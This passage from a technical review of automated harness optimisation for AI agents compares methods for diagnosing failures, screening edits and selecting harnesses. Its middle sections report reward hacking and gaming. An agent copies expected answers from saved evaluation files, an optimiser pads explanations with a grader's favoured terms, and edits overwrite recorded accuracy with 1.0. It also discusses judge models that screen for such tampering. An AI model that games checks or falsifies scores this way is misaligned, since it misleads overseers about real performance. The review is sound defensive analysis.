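| No structured diagnosis | 51.1% | 50.7% | 38.1% | 21.6% |
| No check for regressions | 55.6% | 53.3% | 39.3% | 24.5% |
| Meta-Harness | 56.7% | 54.7% | 40.4% | 23.5% |

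The gains of 6.3 to 18.4 are in percentage points. In relative terms, success rose by 17% over the initial harness on AppWorld and by about half on Terminal-Bench, where the initial harness scored much lower.

Prompt edits alone produced 40% of the full gain on GAIA, 25% on SWE-Bench Verified and only 11% on the other two benchmarks. This is the best evidence here that an optimiser needs access to more than prompts, and it suggests that STRACE's restriction to prompts could reduce the gains for some agents, although the two systems have no benchmark in common.

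Without the repair operators, HarnessFix could edit the harness freely but did little better than with prompt edits alone. Meta-Harness also edits freely and scored higher than this version on every benchmark, so free editing is not necessarily the problem. Meta-Harness had earlier harnesses, scores and runs to learn from, and it used 63.5% to 100.5% more tokens than the full HarnessFix. The rest of HarnessFix may depend on the operators to turn a diagnosis into a sensible patch.

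HarnessFix beat Meta-Harness by 2.6 to 5.0 points. On Terminal-Bench, the lead was three successes in 102 runs. Chen and colleagues report p-values between 0.00024 and 0.00049 for their comparisons with other methods. They appear to have counted each of the three runs on each benchmark as a separate comparison, because a sign test gives those values for 12 wins out of 12 and 11 out of 11. Runs on the same benchmark share the same tasks, so they are not independent. Counting each benchmark once, four wins out of four would give a p-value of about 0.06.

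The diagnoses were good when checked against three annotators' labels for 80 failed test runs, 20 from each benchmark. The model identified the cause in 53.8% of the runs from the raw trajectory. Adding data-flow links raised this to 68.8%, control-flow links to 75.0%, and the full record, with its anchors and layers, to 83.8%. Accuracy in finding the right place in the harness rose from 50.0% to 81.3%.

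These numbers are much higher than the scores on Who&When or TraceElephant for naming the responsible step, but the runs may have been easier, because the model named the right step in 55% of them even from the raw trajectory. The annotators also labelled only failures that came from the harness, so the test does not show whether HarnessFix can recognise a failure that no edit to the harness would prevent.

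### Where developers find faults

The repair operators come from a survey of 30 popular open-source agents. Chen and colleagues collected about 57,780 development records, including bug reports, code changes and release notes. A language model classified 26,174 of them (45.3%) as concerning the harness, including some from every project, and people checked samples of its work.

The survey found flaws in all seven layers. Flaws in the lifecycle, tools and observability layers were the most widespread, appearing in 29 of the 30 projects. Lifecycle flaws were more common in agents built for long tasks, and verification flaws in projects built around benchmarks.

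The survey supports giving an optimiser access to the whole harness, but it does not measure how often each layer causes a run to fail. One fault can produce a bug report, a code change and a release note, and so count three times. Developers also record only the faults they notice, and an error that the code catches, like the one in the Venmo example, is easy to miss.

Harness bugs are hard to repair as well as to find. *AgentBug-Smith* (Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which coding agents repaired 4.67% of harness bugs, compared with 40.67% of general software bugs. Harness bugs are harder to repair partly because they often depend on outside services and appear only in particular states. The agents in that study are now old, but Cheng and colleagues still found limited success on a new set of 200 harness bugs. Giving agents repair advice distilled from past fixes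 increased their repair rate by 6.32%.

### Grouping diagnoses into recurring faults

A failed run may contain a one-off mistake, such as a mistyped search pattern. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) warn in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* that an optimiser that reacts to every such mistake will fill the harness with needless or contradictory rules. Grouping failures shows which problems recur.

It can also reveal faults that no single run would expose. *Taxi* (2026), which analyses agents in production, describes a search tool that couldn't handle regular expressions (text-matching patterns) and returned no matches instead of an error. In any one run, this looked like an ordinary search with no results. The fault became obvious only from a large group of nearly identical failures.

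Jiang and colleagues group the error signals from each batch by cause. Each group gets an overall severity, some representative failed runs and a suggested direction for the fix, and the optimiser prioritises groups that are large and severe. Where there is a reference, taking the cause from the first divergence keeps later consequences from forming their own groups. The optimiser also keeps groups with a single member, because merging a rare fault into the nearest large group could hide it.

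Causes such as "omitted argument" or "stopped too early" describe what went wrong but not which component caused it. An agent may omit an argument because the tool description is unclear, or because the control code removed the documentation from the conversation. HarnessFix has anchors to help identify the component, but Jiang and colleagues leave this to the optimiser's judgement. Their published examples include edits to skills, scripts, prompts, tool descriptions and control code.

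In an ablation by Jiang and colleagues, removing the grouping lowered accuracy by 18.3 points, to 68.6%. The optimiser still received every error signal, but separately, and they argue that this led to fragmented and conflicting edits. It also lost the information about which faults were common, which may have mattered just as much. STRACE solved five fewer tasks when it stopped selecting failures, which is much weaker evidence in the same direction.

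*Ecdysis* (2026) takes a different view of rare failures and prioritises groups that cover at least two tasks, since repeated failures on one task do not show that the fault is general. The choice matters for small batches. If a fault affects 2% of tasks, a batch of 40 has a 55% chance of containing it at least once,

$$1-0.98^{40}\approx 55\%,$$

but only a 19% chance of containing it twice. Requiring two tasks would usually delay the repair of a real but rare fault. Keeping single-member groups avoids the delay but also keeps accidents. An optimiser could store them without acting on them, and edit the harness when a second case appears in a later batch.

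Researchers also disagree about what to group failures by. *Self-Harness* (2026) uses the error the checker reports, what the agent did and how that behaviour contributed to the failure, because two runs may both time out for different reasons and need different repairs. *ActiveSaddler* (2026) groups failures by symptom and stores the root causes as evidence, but tells the model not to merge failures with different causes. Symptoms are easier to observe than causes, so a mistaken diagnosis does less damage to the groups, but someone still has to find the cause before making an edit.

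### When the cause labels are wrong

Grouping reduces the effect of scattered labelling mistakes but strengthens consistent ones. Suppose a faulty tool description causes ten of 15 failures and a bad prompt causes the other five. The model labels the five correctly but gets four of the ten wrong. If it spreads those four over causes other than the prompt, the tool group still leads six to five. If it attributes all four to the prompt, the prompt group leads nine to six, and the optimiser edits the wrong component first. At the same rates, collecting 150 failures would widen that lead to 90 to 60 rather than correct it.

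STRACE's rule of blaming the router by default could easily create this kind of bias, and so could a set of false references. If several answer-given runs leave out exchanges to reach a known sales total, the ordinary runs will all diverge from them at the same point, and a false rule about exchanges will look like the fix for a common fault.

A model may also group faults incorrectly. It may give one fault two names, such as "wrong table" and "misread schema", so that neither group looks important. Or it may put different faults under one name. A group called "empty result" could contain queries to the wrong table and queries in the wrong time zone, and an edit that fixes the table errors will leave the time zone errors in place.

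*ProbeAgent* (2026) checks for this by having a model describe each group. A group remains unresolved unless its description fits every failure in it and none of the most similar failures outside it. This should catch the mixed "empty result" group if the model describes its members accurately. However, the same model writes the description and judges whether it fits, so it could make the same mistake in both steps and approve a wrong description.

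More evidence can settle some doubtful cases. When the cause is unclear, *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) adds logging or runs a targeted comparison before changing the harness. It also links each edit to the failures it should fix and checks that the agent's runs used the edit. That check would have shown that the Balatro warning, which a coding error kept out of every request, was never used.

Sometimes it is right to leave the harness unchanged. *EvoGen-Harness* (2026), which works on agents that generate images, scores five parts of the harness and a "no patch" option for failures that are better explained by chance, an unclear request or weak evidence. Shah and Kathrotia's test is more specific. They blame the harness if the model's reasoning identifies the right fix but a tool rejects it. They blame the model, and leave the harness alone, if the tools work, the model can still see the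 information and every retry still fails on the subject matter.

The second half of that test is too strict for some agents. A model that does not know how a company dates its traffic tables will fail every time, even with perfect tools, but one sentence in a skill could explain the convention. It would be better to ask whether a short text can provide the missing knowledge.

### What each method needs

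The three main methods suit different situations, mainly because they need different information.

| Method | What it needs | What it edits | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRACE | Source code or harness files, and logs that separate the components | Prompts | One model sees the whole conversation, or the fault is in code |
| HarnessFix | Harness files, full requests and responses, and validation tasks | Prompts, tools and code | The logs omit an error or effect, or no repair operator fits |
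| HarnessEvolve (Jiang and colleagues) | Correct answers, and a sound reference for each failed task where possible | Prompts, skills, tools and code | References are missing or false, or the cause labels are biased |

Someone who can see only a closed agent's log cannot use STRACE or HarnessFix as designed. *DeFA* could still help them find the step where an error occurred, but not the file that caused it. If the source is available but correct answers are scarce, HarnessFix is a better choice than HarnessEvolve, though it still needs a way to score its validation tasks. *AutoSaddler* also works from trajectories and can edit prompts, tools and the code that connects them.

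If the diagnoses remain unreliable, an experiment can show which component is worth editing. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) optimised four parts of a harness one at a time for a small agent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Optimising the control instructions raised success by 11.9 percentage points on 134 held-out tasks. The gains from the other three parts added up to 4.4 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. The agent could already phrase its actions and make a plan, but it repeated unproductive actions and stopped too early.

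This approach doesn't rely on a model to identify the faulty component, but it requires a separate optimisation for each part of the harness. It can also miss faults that need two edits at once. In the Venmo example, showing the agent the API error might achieve little if the harness still lets it finish, and blocking completion might leave the agent stuck if it can't see the error.

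## Shortcuts an optimiser can take and how edits are screened for them

After choosing a component, the optimiser writes an edit, but the edit that raises the score most may not improve the agent. In the earlier batch of 40 questions, a sentence about dates raised the sales agent's correct answers from 24 to 29. Copying the answers to the 16 questions it originally missed into the prompt would raise that number to 40 without helping the agent answer new questions. The measured score $\hat J$ would rise by 40 percentage points, while the expected score $J$ would stay almost the same.

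The optimiser has everything it needs to write such an edit, because it reads the failed questions and, in the method of Jiang and colleagues, successful runs that end in the correct answers. Whether the edit counts as an improvement then depends on performance on the same questions. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an optimiser can exploit a flaw in its score without understanding it, by keeping whatever scores highest.

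The problem seems to be common. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) attributes an average of 54% of the gain to overfitting across 21 settings where harness optimisation significantly improved results. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found no meaningful gain on unseen command-line tasks and suggests that task-specific shortcuts may be the reason.

### Five kinds of shortcut

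*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) distinguishes loopholes in what a model can see, such as a leaked answer, from loopholes in how a learned reward is computed, such as a preference for a certain style. A harness optimiser can exploit either kind and write the exploit into the harness, where it affects every later run.

| Shortcut | Example with the sales agent | Does it still work on held-out tasks? |
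|---|---|---|
| Answers written into a prompt or tool | The prompt states how many orders the shop shipped in March | No |
| Too many task-specific examples | A skill gains 20 solved training questions, and the agent imitates the nearest one | Only on very similar tasks |
| Wording fitted to an automated grader | Every explanation opens with accounting terms that the grader rewards | Yes, if the same grader marks them |
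| Use of an exposed answer file | The agent finds saved results from an earlier test and repeats the expected answer | Yes, if the file covers them |
| A suggested fix that carries the answer over from a reference | The hint reads "leave out exchanges to get 412", and the optimiser makes it a rule | Only where the rule happens to fit |

A suggested fix can leak an answer only in methods that use reference trajectories. A reference that passes verification still ends with the correct answer, so a hint drawn from it can contain that answer.

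Adding examples is sometimes legitimate, since one or two can show an agent how to apply a rule. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) requires an example to replace names and dates with placeholders, rebuild the pattern of a case instead of quoting it, and state the principle behind the right action. If nobody can state a principle, the example probably teaches only its own case.

An optimiser that can reach the scoring code can also falsify the score. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) shows a large, mostly harmless harness change in which two lines overwrote the recorded accuracy with 1.0. Jiang and colleagues assign scoring to a separate agent, which should prevent this.

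### A perfect score from exposed answers

Wahi spent several months running automatic prompt optimisation on contract analysis, legal compliance and code assessment, and recorded eleven ways the scores went wrong. In one, an agent passed all 47 cases in a commercial contracts set, even though one case had a faulty reference answer that required the agent to report a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal breach. Reading the contract properly would not lead to that answer, so an agent could pass at most 46 cases without cheating.

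The logs showed that the agent had found saved results of earlier evaluations in its workspace and repeated the expected answers. Wahi then deleted the saved results, removed the agent's file tools and ran the same skill again. This time the agent scored 68.1% (32 of 47). The agent had also scored 100% on five other sets, where its scores in clean runs ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

The clean runs removed both the saved results and the tools, so some of the lost cases may have needed the tools. In one tool-free test, the prompt still told the agent to open a reference file, and four cases timed out until the optimiser rewrote the instruction. Deleting only the saved results would have given a better estimate of how much the answers contributed.

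The execution agent took this shortcut, not the optimiser, but the shortcut would still mislead an optimiser. A perfect score leaves the optimiser no failures to learn from, and an edit that makes the agent search its workspace more thoroughly looks like an improvement. In later runs, Wahi's checks rejected three proposed edits that contained instructions for the agent to read files or run commands.

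### A gain from the grader's vocabulary

In the compliance sets, the agent decided whether a contract clause broke a rule, quoted the offending passage and explained why. A language model graded the explanation against one written by a human reviewer. The optimiser found that this grader favoured certain terms and made the agent open every explanation with a fixed preamble containing them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change.

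The size of the jump from 23.1% to 80.0% is uncertain. No compliance set has more than 19 cases, so if both figures come from one set, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, while 80.0% requires a multiple of five. The two figures would therefore cover different numbers of cases. The grader had also been failing some correct explanations because they lacked a standard phrase, so part of the rise may have corrected unfair marks, but the agent had not become better at finding defects. Held-out tasks marked by the same grader would have shown the same false gain. Wahi detected it only by scoring the decisions separately.

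Errors in the scoring code or the answer key can also reward a bad edit. In an early experiment, an optimiser meant to improve an automated code reviewer replaced the reviewer's scoring instructions with a placeholder. The reviewer's output became unreadable, so the scoring program gave every piece of code a default mark of 3 out of 5. Those marks were slightly closer to the reference scores than the original ones (an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96), so the system selected the broken prompt. In another case, a data error had marked a contract as compliant even though it lacked the required tax clauses. The agent's correct warning counted as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules.

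These are one engineer's observations of an internal system, from single runs on sets of 9 to 100 cases with one family of models. They show that such shortcuts occur in practice, but not how often.

### How the quality gate works

Jiang and colleagues screen each edit before they spend any runs on testing it:

1. A language model compares the changes to each file with the failed questions and their correct answers, and gives the file a leakage score from 0 to 1.
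2. The gate counts the worked examples that the edit adds to each file.
3. If any file has a leakage score above 0.8 or more than five new examples, the gate rejects the edit and returns a written reason.
4. The optimiser can revise a rejected edit up to three times. If the last revision fails too, it abandons the edit and moves on to the next batch.

Suppose the sales agent's March count was 18 orders too high because it included cancelled orders, and leaving out exchanges gave the right total only by coincidence. The table shows three edits the optimiser might propose, with invented but plausible leakage scores. None of the edits adds a worked example.

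| Proposed edit | Leakage score | Gate's decision |
|---|---:|---|
| "Cancelled orders never shipped. Leave them out when counting shipments." | 0.1 | Accepts |
| "The shop shipped 412 orders in March." | 0.95 | Rejects |
| "When counting shipments for the last month of a quarter, leave out exchanges." | 0.4 | Accepts |

The gate handles both the copied answer and the rule on cancelled orders correctly. The rule about exchanges is a shortcut because it fixes the March question but will give the wrong total in June. It contains neither the question nor the answer, so a judge looking for copied material is unlikely to reject it.

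Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would stop this rule but would probably also block useful ones, because many good rules are specific. Wahi suggests asking whether a rule would still be correct if someone replaced every task in the evaluation set. The rule is sound if the shop's accounting policy excludes exchanges, but not if the optimiser inferred it from one failed total, even if the wording is identical. The judge therefore cannot decide from the text of an edit alone and needs to know where the rule came from. An optimiser could help by attaching its evidence, such as the relevant page of the shop's policy.

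The optimiser can also satisfy the limit on examples without avoiding the problem. The limit applies to each file in each edit, so an edit to eight files could add 40 examples, as many as there are questions in a batch. Twenty accepted edits could add 100 examples to a single file. The number of examples also doesn't determine how much the agent changes. Wahi notes in the paper on optimising scores that one line can alter behaviour substantially, while a long addition may do very little. Both of the gate's checks concern added text, so they would not have stopped the optimiser from deleting the tax rules.

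### Whether the gate explains the gain

Without the quality gate, accuracy on CloudCoreNetwork-QA fell from 86.9% to 80.1%. Jiang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the gate helps prevent shortcut learning and overfitting, but they do not test this directly.

If the gate works by blocking shortcuts, removing it should reduce test accuracy without lowering training accuracy. Jiang and colleagues report only the test result. They also remove the leakage check and the example limit together, so the 6.8-point loss could come from either. Testing two more versions, each with only one of the checks, would separate their effects, as would counting rejections by reason. The published progress charts show many rejected edits but not whether each failed the quality gate or the later accuracy test.

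The 6.8-point difference has other possible explanations. Long lists of examples could distract the model even if no example contains an answer. Removing the gate also removes the revisions, so an edit that could have had up to four drafts now has only one. Luck could also explain part of the difference, which would be about 1.3 standard errors if the test had 100 questions.

Copied answers do harm by taking the place of a repair. Once the prompt contains the March total, the agent passes that question, and the optimiser no longer receives the failure that would have led it to the cancelled orders. The copied answers would not lower test accuracy by themselves, because the agent can ignore a sentence about March when the question is about July.

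An outside test suggests that shortcuts can still get past the gate. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a reduced-budget version of the method on synthetic accounting tasks. Its gain fell from 11.7 points to 3.0 once they removed known shortcuts shared by the whole benchmark. A comparison with individual failed questions is poorly suited to catching shortcuts of this kind.

### How far to trust a model as the judge

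Jiang and colleagues do not report how often their leakage judge is right. Wang and colleagues measured something similar, namely how well models judge whether a given harness edit is tampering. They had GPT-5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits into recorded harness changes from three self-improving agents. One edit in each pair tampered with the process, for instance by recording a false score, and the other did the same job in the same place without tampering.

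Accuracy ranged from 53.7% for a small Qwen model, barely above chance, to 90.4% for Claude Opus 5. Price was a poor predictor of accuracy, since GPT-5.6 Luna reached 89.6% for about $3 while Opus 5 cost about $97. When the models had to find the tampering themselves, which is closer to what a gate does, Opus 5 flagged 84.2% of the tampered edits and 9.4% of the untampered ones. These results are for score tampering, so a judge that screens for leaked answers could do better or worse.

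Revisions make even a good judge more lenient, just as repeated attempts let more false references through. If a leakage judge catches 84.2% of bad drafts and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of four equally bad drafts gets through is

$$1-0.842^4\approx 50\%.$$

A good edit also benefits, because the judge would almost never reject it four times. In practice, the optimiser writes each new draft in response to a rejection, so the drafts are not independent.

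If the optimiser is told that the March total is a leaked answer, it might look again and find the cancelled orders, or it might remove the number but keep its effect, which would give the rule about exchanges. Both revisions pass the gate. Wahi describes the same risk in a system where the optimiser keeps the objections to its earlier drafts. An edit that passes on the third attempt may be better, or it may just match the reviewer's preferences more closely. Jiang and colleagues' published algorithm gives the optimiser only the latest reason, so it has less to learn from.

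Model training provides some evidence of this effect. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studied models that exploited loopholes in regulations. As each loophole closed, the models kept adapting and learned to hack rewards "in the dialect of compliance". The comparison is loose because sustained training changed those models' weights, whereas a harness optimiser gets three revisions.

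Someone running a gate could test for the effect with a second judge whose reasons the optimiser never sees. If that judge rejects edits that passed after a revision more often than edits that passed at once, the optimiser may be learning to satisfy the gate. Returning only the type of violation would reveal less about the gate's judge but make genuine corrections harder.

Rewriting the judge's instructions may not help much. Wahi tried to bring an automated code reviewer's scores closer to reference scores for 54 code directories, but four rounds of clearer definitions and stricter rules produced no improvement. Having the model write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. This change is easy enough to try on a leakage judge, but the gain amounts to only five directories, and a model had produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54.

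### Checks that do not depend on a model's opinion

In Wahi's system, a program's rejection always overrides a model's approval. A reviewer model approved six edits that then lowered the measured score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Over about 50 rounds, the system logged 13 rejections or reversals, including those six. Not all 13 were successes for the automatic checks. The count includes the placeholder prompt, which only a person had noticed, and some of the rejected examples were within the limit in the optimiser's own instructions.

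Text matching is the simplest of these checks. Wahi's rule rejects an edit that copies about ten consecutive words from a training case or contains an identifier found in only one case. Wahi leaves this search to the reviewer model, but a short program could do it more reliably and with almost no computation. In one of Wahi's runs, diagnosing, writing and reviewing an edit took about 15,000 tokens, compared with 45 million for running the test cases.

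Searching for ten-word matches catches copied passages but misses paraphrases and short answers such as "412", which is a single word. Searching for the answers themselves would catch the short ones but would also raise false alarms. If the answer to any training question is 50, for example, the search will flag a tool description that mentions a limit of 50 rows.

An unpassable test reveals a leak without anyone having to know how it happened. Wahi's faulty contract case did this by accident, and later versions of the system included such cases on purpose. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench, built entirely on this idea, in which any passing solution must have exploited the test.

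One unpassable case detects only a leak that includes its own answer. If an edit contains the answers to a randomly chosen fraction $r$ of the failed training tasks, and $k$ of those tasks are unpassable, the chance of detecting the leak is roughly

$$1-(1-r)^k.$$

With $r=20\%$, the test has a 20% chance of catching a shortcut with one unpassable case and a 67% chance with five. It will miss a rule that suits one task or a preamble that raises the grader's score, because neither contains the unpassable answer. An agent could also fail the case deliberately, though Wahi has not seen this happen.

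The agent always fails unpassable tests, so they always appear among the failures that the optimiser tries to repair. Even an optimiser that does not cheat might respond to the faulty contract case by adding a rule against full stops. Hiding these cases from the optimiser prevents this, but then they detect only leaks that the execution agent finds itself and miss answers that the optimiser copies. A compromise would be to show the optimiser a few of these cases and discard any edit written mainly to fix them.

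Keeping answers outside the sandbox, the restricted environment where the agent works, prevents the agent from using them, rather than detecting when it has. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) adds the reference answers and grading tests to the environment only after the agent has finished. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) also hides held-out results from the optimiser and saves every candidate harness so people can audit it later.

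Thaman tested thirteen models, mostly from 2025 or earlier, on data, log-analysis and programming tasks that offered opportunities to cheat, with the grader running outside the sandbox. Simple changes that made the environment stricter cut the share of runs with an exploit by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models solved as many tasks as before. One model had copied its answer from grading data left in the workspace, and it solved the task honestly after Thaman removed that data. By contrast, performance dropped sharply in Wahi's clean runs, where the agents also lost their tools.

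A sandbox does not stop an optimiser from using answers it already has, and an optimiser that works from reference trajectories needs the training answers. The sandbox also does not remove solutions in the task's own material, such as a fix in a repository's later history. In the Multi-Task study, every task description forbids the use of published solutions, but the agent can ignore this instruction.

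| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | Long passages and unusual names copied from training tasks | Paraphrases, short answers and wording fitted to the grader |
| Unpassable tests | Leaks from any source that include the test's own answer | Leaks of other answers, and narrow rules that contain no answer |
| Answers outside the sandbox | Answers the agent would read during a run | Answers the optimiser writes into the harness, public solutions and flaws in the grader |

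The rule about exchanges would pass all of these checks because it copies no text, contains no answer and needs no exposed file. The only way to find its error is to run the edited agent on more questions, including some about June.

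## Deciding which changes to keep

An edit that passes the quality gate still has to prove itself in actual runs. Jiang and colleagues call this test the performance gate. The edited agent runs on the current batch of training tasks and on the two batches before it. Let $\theta$ be the current harness, $\theta'$ the edited one, and $\hat J_B$ the share of the tasks in batch $B$ that a harness solves. After batch $B_j$, the gate accepts the edit if

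$$\hat J_{B_j}(\theta')-\hat J_{B_j}(\theta)\ge\delta\quad\text{and}\quad\hat J_{B_l}(\theta)-\hat J_{B_l}(\theta')\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for } l=j-2,\ j-1.$$

Accuracy on the current batch must rise by at least the margin $\delta$, and accuracy on either earlier batch may fall by at most the tolerance $\varepsilon$. The second condition is meant to catch regressions.

The published settings are lenient. Each batch has 40 tasks, and $\delta=0$, so an edit that leaves the score unchanged meets the first condition. The tolerance is $\varepsilon=0.025$, or one task in 40, so an edit may lower the score on each earlier batch by one task. Both conditions compare totals rather than individual tasks, so an edit that fixes five tasks and breaks five others counts as no change.

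The gate tests each edit on earlier tasks from only the previous two batches. With 400 training tasks split into ten batches, an edit made after the last batch is not tested on the first seven. The optimiser reshuffles the tasks and restarts the batch count before each pass, so the first edit of every pass is not tested on any earlier tasks.

### The snapshot pool

An accepted harness becomes the current one immediately, and the optimiser also saves a copy, called a snapshot, in a pool $V$. The pool starts with the initial harness, and the optimiser never empties it. At the end of each pass (an epoch), every snapshot runs on the validation tasks, and the optimiser continues from the one with the highest score:

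$$\theta^*=\arg\max_{\theta\in V}\hat J_{\text{val}}(\theta).$$

A pass ends early if the performance gate rejects ten changes in a row. The search stops after 20 passes, or after five passes without a better validation score.

If a harmful edit passes the gate, the optimiser can return to an earlier harness in the pool. This restores the whole harness, so any good edits made after the harmful one are lost unless the optimiser finds them again. Because the initial harness stays in the pool, the final choice can't score lower than it on validation, though its true accuracy could be lower.

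Jiang and colleagues present the gate and the pool as their protection against catastrophic forgetting, but their ablation does not include a version without either, so we don't know how much the two contribute. We can, however, calculate how well the gate separates good edits from useless ones.

### How often a useless edit passes

Suppose an edit has no effect, every run of every task succeeds with probability 0.6, and both harnesses make fresh runs on all three batches. Let $D$ be the number of tasks the edited agent solves in a batch minus the number the current agent solves. Each count has a variance of $40\times0.6\times0.4=9.6$, so $D$ has mean 0, variance 19.2 and standard deviation about 4.4.

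1. The chance of an exact tie is about $1/(4.4\sqrt{2\pi})$, or 9%. The other 91% divides equally between a higher and a lower score, so the edited agent ties or wins on the current batch with probability $0.09+0.455\approx0.55$.
2. On an earlier batch the edited agent may also finish one task behind, which happens another 9% of the time. That gives about 0.63.
3. The three batches contain different tasks, so the probabilities multiply:

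$$0.55\times0.63\times0.63\approx 0.22.$$

A useless edit therefore passes 22% of the time. The chance is 55% for the first edit of a pass and 35% for the second, because there are fewer earlier batches to check.

Under the same assumptions, an edit that raises true accuracy from 60% to 65% passes the gate about 45% of the time, and one that lowers it to 55% passes about 8% of the time. The gate therefore favours good edits, but not by much. If one edit in ten adds five points and the other nine have no effect, fewer than one in five accepted edits will be useful. An optimiser whose edits no longer improve accuracy will still add one to the harness about every five batches.

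Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes false acceptance more common. Suppose that of the 40 tasks in each batch, 20 always succeed, 12 always fail and eight have a 50% chance of success. Average accuracy is still 60%, but the scores of two equivalent harnesses differ less, so ties and one-task losses are more frequent. The chance that a useless edit passes rises to 36%. If every task had a fixed outcome, it would tie on all three batches and always pass.

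These figures also assume fresh runs, which may bias them in the opposite direction. The published algorithm does not specify whether the current harness runs the earlier batches again or the optimiser reuses its recorded scores. A recorded score often comes from the run that got the harness accepted, so it is too high on average. An edited agent compared with it would fail more often than these figures suggest.

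### Picking the best of many snapshots

Useless edits that pass the gate also distort the final choice. Suppose the pool holds 20 snapshots that all have a true accuracy of 60%, and each runs once on 100 validation tasks. A single score has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, and the highest of 20 independent scores averages 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The winner will score about 69%, although its true accuracy is the same as the others'.

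Predictable tasks let more useless edits through the gate, but they also reduce the inflation in the winning score. If only a fifth of the validation tasks are uncertain, again with a 50% chance each, the inflation shrinks from nine points to about four.

When the snapshots differ in quality, choosing the top scorer still tends to select a better harness. Rerunning the winner on the same validation tasks removes the luck of the original runs from its score, but the score may still be too high because the snapshot happens to suit those tasks better than others of the same kind. Correcting for both requires testing it on tasks that played no part in the choice.

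### Larger batches, repeated runs or a positive margin

With these settings, collecting more runs to reduce noise would not keep useless edits out. The table applies the earlier calculation to four versions of the gate, all with a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points. It counts only the edited agent's runs.

| Version of the gate | Runs per edit | Useless edit passes | Edit worth five points passes |
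|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 tasks per batch, no margin | 120 | 22% | 45% |
| 160 tasks per batch, no margin | 480 | 25% | 72% |
| 40 tasks per batch, margin of five points | 120 | 15% | 34% |
| 160 tasks per batch, margin of five points | 480 | 10% | 45% |

Quadrupling the batch lets many more good edits through, but also slightly more useless ones. A useless edit meets the first condition about half the time however large the batch is, and as the noise shrinks, nearly all accidental losses fall within the 2.5-point tolerance. With very large batches, a useless edit's chance of passing would approach 50%.

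A margin is the only improvement in the table that needs no extra runs, but it rejects some good edits. Combining it with four times as many runs halves the rate of false acceptance and leaves good edits as likely to be accepted as before. The extra runs may be worthwhile near the end of a search, when most remaining ideas are poor. Early on, a strict gate could easily reject the best edits.

In this model, running the original 40 tasks four times each would give the same figures as running 160 tasks. In practice, repeated runs show more precisely whether an edit helps those 40 tasks, while a larger batch also shows how it affects other kinds of task. New tasks are usually better for catching regressions.

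### How AutoSaddler tests its edits

*AutoSaddler*, the optimiser by Park and colleagues, uses a small batch as a cheap first filter and a larger validation set for the real test. One iteration goes as follows:

1. The current harness runs on a small batch of training tasks.
2. An optimiser built with Anthropic's software kit for agents reads the trajectories and the harness code, weighs several possible causes and writes an edit. It cannot see the evaluation code or the benchmark data.
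3. The edited harness repeats the same batch. If it solves more tasks than before, it also runs on the validation set. A tie is not enough.
4. Whether or not the edit passed, another agent sorts the tasks into fixed, regressed, still failing and still passing, and writes down lessons.
5. A third agent reads the whole history and assembles the next harness. It can return to any earlier version or combine edits from several.

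The harness with the highest validation score is selected at the end. On GAIA2's simulated assistant tasks, each iteration uses six training runs. A pass covers 75 training tasks in 25 iterations, which implies batches of three tasks, each run once before and once after the edit. At a success rate of 60%, an edit with no effect would still outscore the old harness on a batch about a third of the time, so most of the filtering has to come from the 65 validation tasks.

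The optimiser must choose from a fixed list of edit types.

| Part of the harness | Edits that change code | Edits that change only text |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | None | Add a rule, revise a rule |
| Tools | Add a tool, change its arguments, repair its code | Rewrite its description |
| Control code | Change the settings or step limit, change the agent's loop | Add a reminder before a particular tool call |

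The optimiser focuses on code in the first pass and on text in the second. One code edit added a tool that looks up crime rates for many postcodes at once, because the agent had been using up its steps on separate queries. A later text edit changed a reminder about email replies. The old version forbade pleasantries, which led the agent to leave out content that the grader checked for, so the new version gave a template to follow.

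### What selection contributed to AutoSaddler

The training, validation and test tasks on GAIA2 belong to different simulated people. Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 throughout and ran each final harness three times on 300 test tasks.

| Version | Mean accuracy | Difference from full AutoSaddler |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full AutoSaddler | 62.0% | |
| Without in-depth diagnosis | 57.8% | −4.2 |
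| Without structured edits | 56.9% | −5.1 |
| GEPA | 54.6% | −7.4 |
| Meta-Harness | 53.2% | −8.8 |
| Initial harness | 53.0% | −9.0 |
| Without generalisation-aware selection | 50.6% | −11.4 |

The last version had neither the validation runs nor the written lessons, and it scored below the initial harness. In a finer comparison on 112 of the test tasks, removing only the validation check lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 50.0%, and removing the lessons as well lowered it to 44.9%. The initial harness scored 51.5% on the same tasks. This comparison is the strongest evidence here that an optimiser needs to test its edits on tasks other than the ones that prompted them.

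The two smaller drops are less certain because each comes from a single optimisation run. Park and colleagues repeated the full optimisation once and reached 58.6% on the 112 tasks, 2.1 points below their first attempt but 7.1 points above the initial harness. Optimising on a different simulated person's tasks gave 57.4%. The optimised harness also raised the score of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, from 30.0% to 35.6% on the full test set.

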